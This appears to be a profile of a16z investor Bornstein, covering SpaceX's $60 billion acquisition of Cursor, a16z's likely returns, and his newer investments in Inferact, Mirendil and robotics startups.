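### The SpaceX deal

By then Cursor had a prospective buyer. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced a partnership with Cursor in April that gave it the option to buy the company later in the year for $60 billion. If it chose not to, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, which Wang and colleagues break down as $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in computing. Cursor had reportedly been negotiating to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

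SpaceX listed on the stock exchange on 12 June and announced four days later that it would go ahead with its acquisition of Cursor. The deal closed on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Newcomer called it the largest purchase ever of a venture-backed startup.

SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. The agreement fixed their total value at $60 billion and based the number of shares on the average price over the seven trading days before the close. SpaceX traded above $200 a share in mid-June, according to Nusca (2026) in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. On the day of the close it stood at $136.20, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. A value of $60 billion equals 300 million shares at $200 each, or roughly 440 million at about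 $136. The formula therefore protected Cursor's owners from the fall over the summer, but it does not protect them from later falls. Newcomer wrote in August that it was unclear when they would be able to sell.

### What a16z made

The price was 150 times the valuation at which a16z first led a round, but the firm's return was a smaller multiple because a startup issues new shares each time it raises more money, which shrinks the earlier owners' percentages. Suppose an investor pays $40 million for 10% of a company valued at $400 million, and later rounds cut that stake to 6%. At $60 billion, the stake is worth $3.6 billion, or 90 times the investment.

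a16z also bought shares at higher prices. Money it put in at $2.5 billion could have grown 24-fold at most.

In April, Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX's Cursor Bid* (2026) reported that a16z was Cursor's largest outside shareholder. Its stake of roughly 10% would be worth about $6 billion at SpaceX's price. Forbes valued the stake at $10 billion, a figure Newcomer repeated in June. The lower estimate fits better with the roughly $8 billion combined value of a16z's stakes in Cursor and OpenRouter. Newcomer's sources said the firm had invested about $320 million in the two companies, which implies a return of around 25 times. Newcomer did not give separate amounts for each company, so the multiple for Cursor alone is not public.

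The stake belonged to a16z's funds, not Bornstein, and most of the profit goes to the funds' outside investors. Partners at venture firms usually receive part of the rest, but his share is not public.

Bornstein and Casado also share credit for the Cursor deal. Many investors praised Bornstein for leading it at the start, Newcomer reported, while Casado oversaw the terms and held the seat on Cursor's board when SpaceX bought the company. Others at a16z were responsible for the OpenRouter investment. Anjney Midha led it before leaving the firm, and a16z has since stressed the roles of Casado and Chris Dixon.

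### Two posts about one company

In an a16z post in August 2024, Bornstein and his colleagues praised Cursor's founders for knowing what they did not need to do, "training a new foundation model, for example". In another post two years later, on the day the sale closed, he, Wang and Casado gave a different reason for believing in the company, attributing its recovery largely to the Composer models.

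The posts don't strictly contradict each other. A company that trains Kimi 2.5 further has not trained a foundation model from scratch, and it avoids most of the expense. The earlier bet on the product also made the later models possible, because programmers using Cursor generated the coding data that the company trained on. Truell's forecast about large companies held up too. At the start of 2025 more than 80% of Cursor's revenue came from individuals, and by the time of the SpaceX deal almost 80% came from businesses, according to Cursor's chief operating officer.

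But the second post centers on Cursor's need for its own models to survive, which the first did not hint at. In June 2026, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) went further in *Investing in Mirendil*, writing approvingly that Cursor was "now pre-training frontier models at SpaceX". Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a foundation model, and Bornstein had once praised Cursor's founders for avoiding it.

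The second post is also generous about how far Cursor recovered on its own. Wang, Bornstein and Casado describe Composer 2.5 as one of Cursor's "homegrown models" and a sign that the company was catching up with the leading labs. But SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026) noted that SpaceX had reportedly lent Cursor tens of thousands of graphics chips to develop that model. The three investors do concede that Cursor needed far more computing power to stay competitive.

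Newcomer gave a less flattering explanation of the price, arguing that the criticisms of Cursor were at least partly true but did not matter because Musk urgently needed a way into AI coding. On that view, Bornstein was right about the product's value but also lucky that a buyer needed it so urgently. Both accounts can be true, since Musk is unlikely to have paid $60 billion for a tool that programmers had abandoned. Neither shows that Cursor could have withstood competition from OpenAI and Anthropic as an independent company.

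### What he covers now

Bornstein's a16z page lists six current investments, including Cursor, Hex and Unconventional AI. The other three are Svix, which delivers automatic messages between software services; Hedra, which generates video of talking characters; and Labelbox, which supplies labelled data for training models. Labelled data was one of the costs Bornstein warned AI startups about in 2020. The list omits Mistral and Coactive, but the page presents it as a selection.

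His newer deals are mostly in tools for building and running AI models. On 22 January 2026, the day after his promotion, he and two colleagues announced that a16z was leading the seed round of Inferact, whose founders maintain vLLM, a free program that runs AI models efficiently. A company serving thousands of requests at once has to group them, reuse work held in memory and adjust each operation to the chip. vLLM handles this for many models and chips, so each company doesn't have to work out every combination itself.

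Bornstein and his co-authors invested because they thought inference was replacing training as the main constraint on AI. Agents were taking more steps per task and generating more text at each step. They had also known the team for years. a16z's first open source grant went to vLLM in 2023, so the grants also helped the firm find a company to invest in.

a16z and Lightspeed jointly led Inferact's $150 million funding round, which valued the company at $800 million, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Inferact Launches With $150 Million Funding At $800M Valuation To Commercialize vLLM*. That is twice Cursor's Series A valuation, though Inferact was at an earlier stage. Inferact plans to sell a commercial version of vLLM while continuing to support the free one. Nearly all the leading inference services already use vLLM, which makes them obvious customers, but they will pay only if the commercial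 version is clearly better than the free one.

In June, Bornstein and Aubakirova announced that a16z was leading Mirendil's seed round. Mirendil trains models to do AI research and is building a product around them so that engineers, and eventually scientists with less technical training, can run their own experiments. The system is meant to propose an experiment, write and run the code, interpret the result and choose the next one, with less and less human help.

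Bornstein and Aubakirova argue for investing in Mirendil because AI research is concentrated in a few large labs. They think AI has too many uses for those labs to develop them all, and that experts elsewhere have data and knowledge the labs lack. They cite Cursor as an outside company that improved its product by training its own models. Most big labs have built research systems like Mirendil's for themselves but have little reason to sell them to competitors. Two of Mirendil's founders came from Anthropic, and one of them, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of such a system there.

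Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins, another investor, described a more ambitious goal in *Mirendil* (2026), predicting that whichever lab automates AI research will end up with a system that keeps getting better at whatever people ask of it. Bornstein and Aubakirova put more weight on giving the tools to outsiders. They mention that Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks, but treat this as evidence of a gap in the market. They do not discuss whether the restriction might have safety reasons, or what limits Mirendil should place on its own system.

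Robotics is the newest area, and his role in it is less clear. His a16z page describes building "the brain for intelligent robots" and mentions robots whose skills fail when someone moves an object, but it does not name a company. The text most likely refers to Embo. Bornstein signed the announcement of that investment with Justine Moore and Raghu Raghuram, and it comes first in a list of his recent posts on the page for a16z's *Inferact* (2026). The firm led Embo's round and the Series A of Eka Robotics, which develops AI for handling objects, but the a16z list of infrastructure deals does not credit the Eka investment to any partner.
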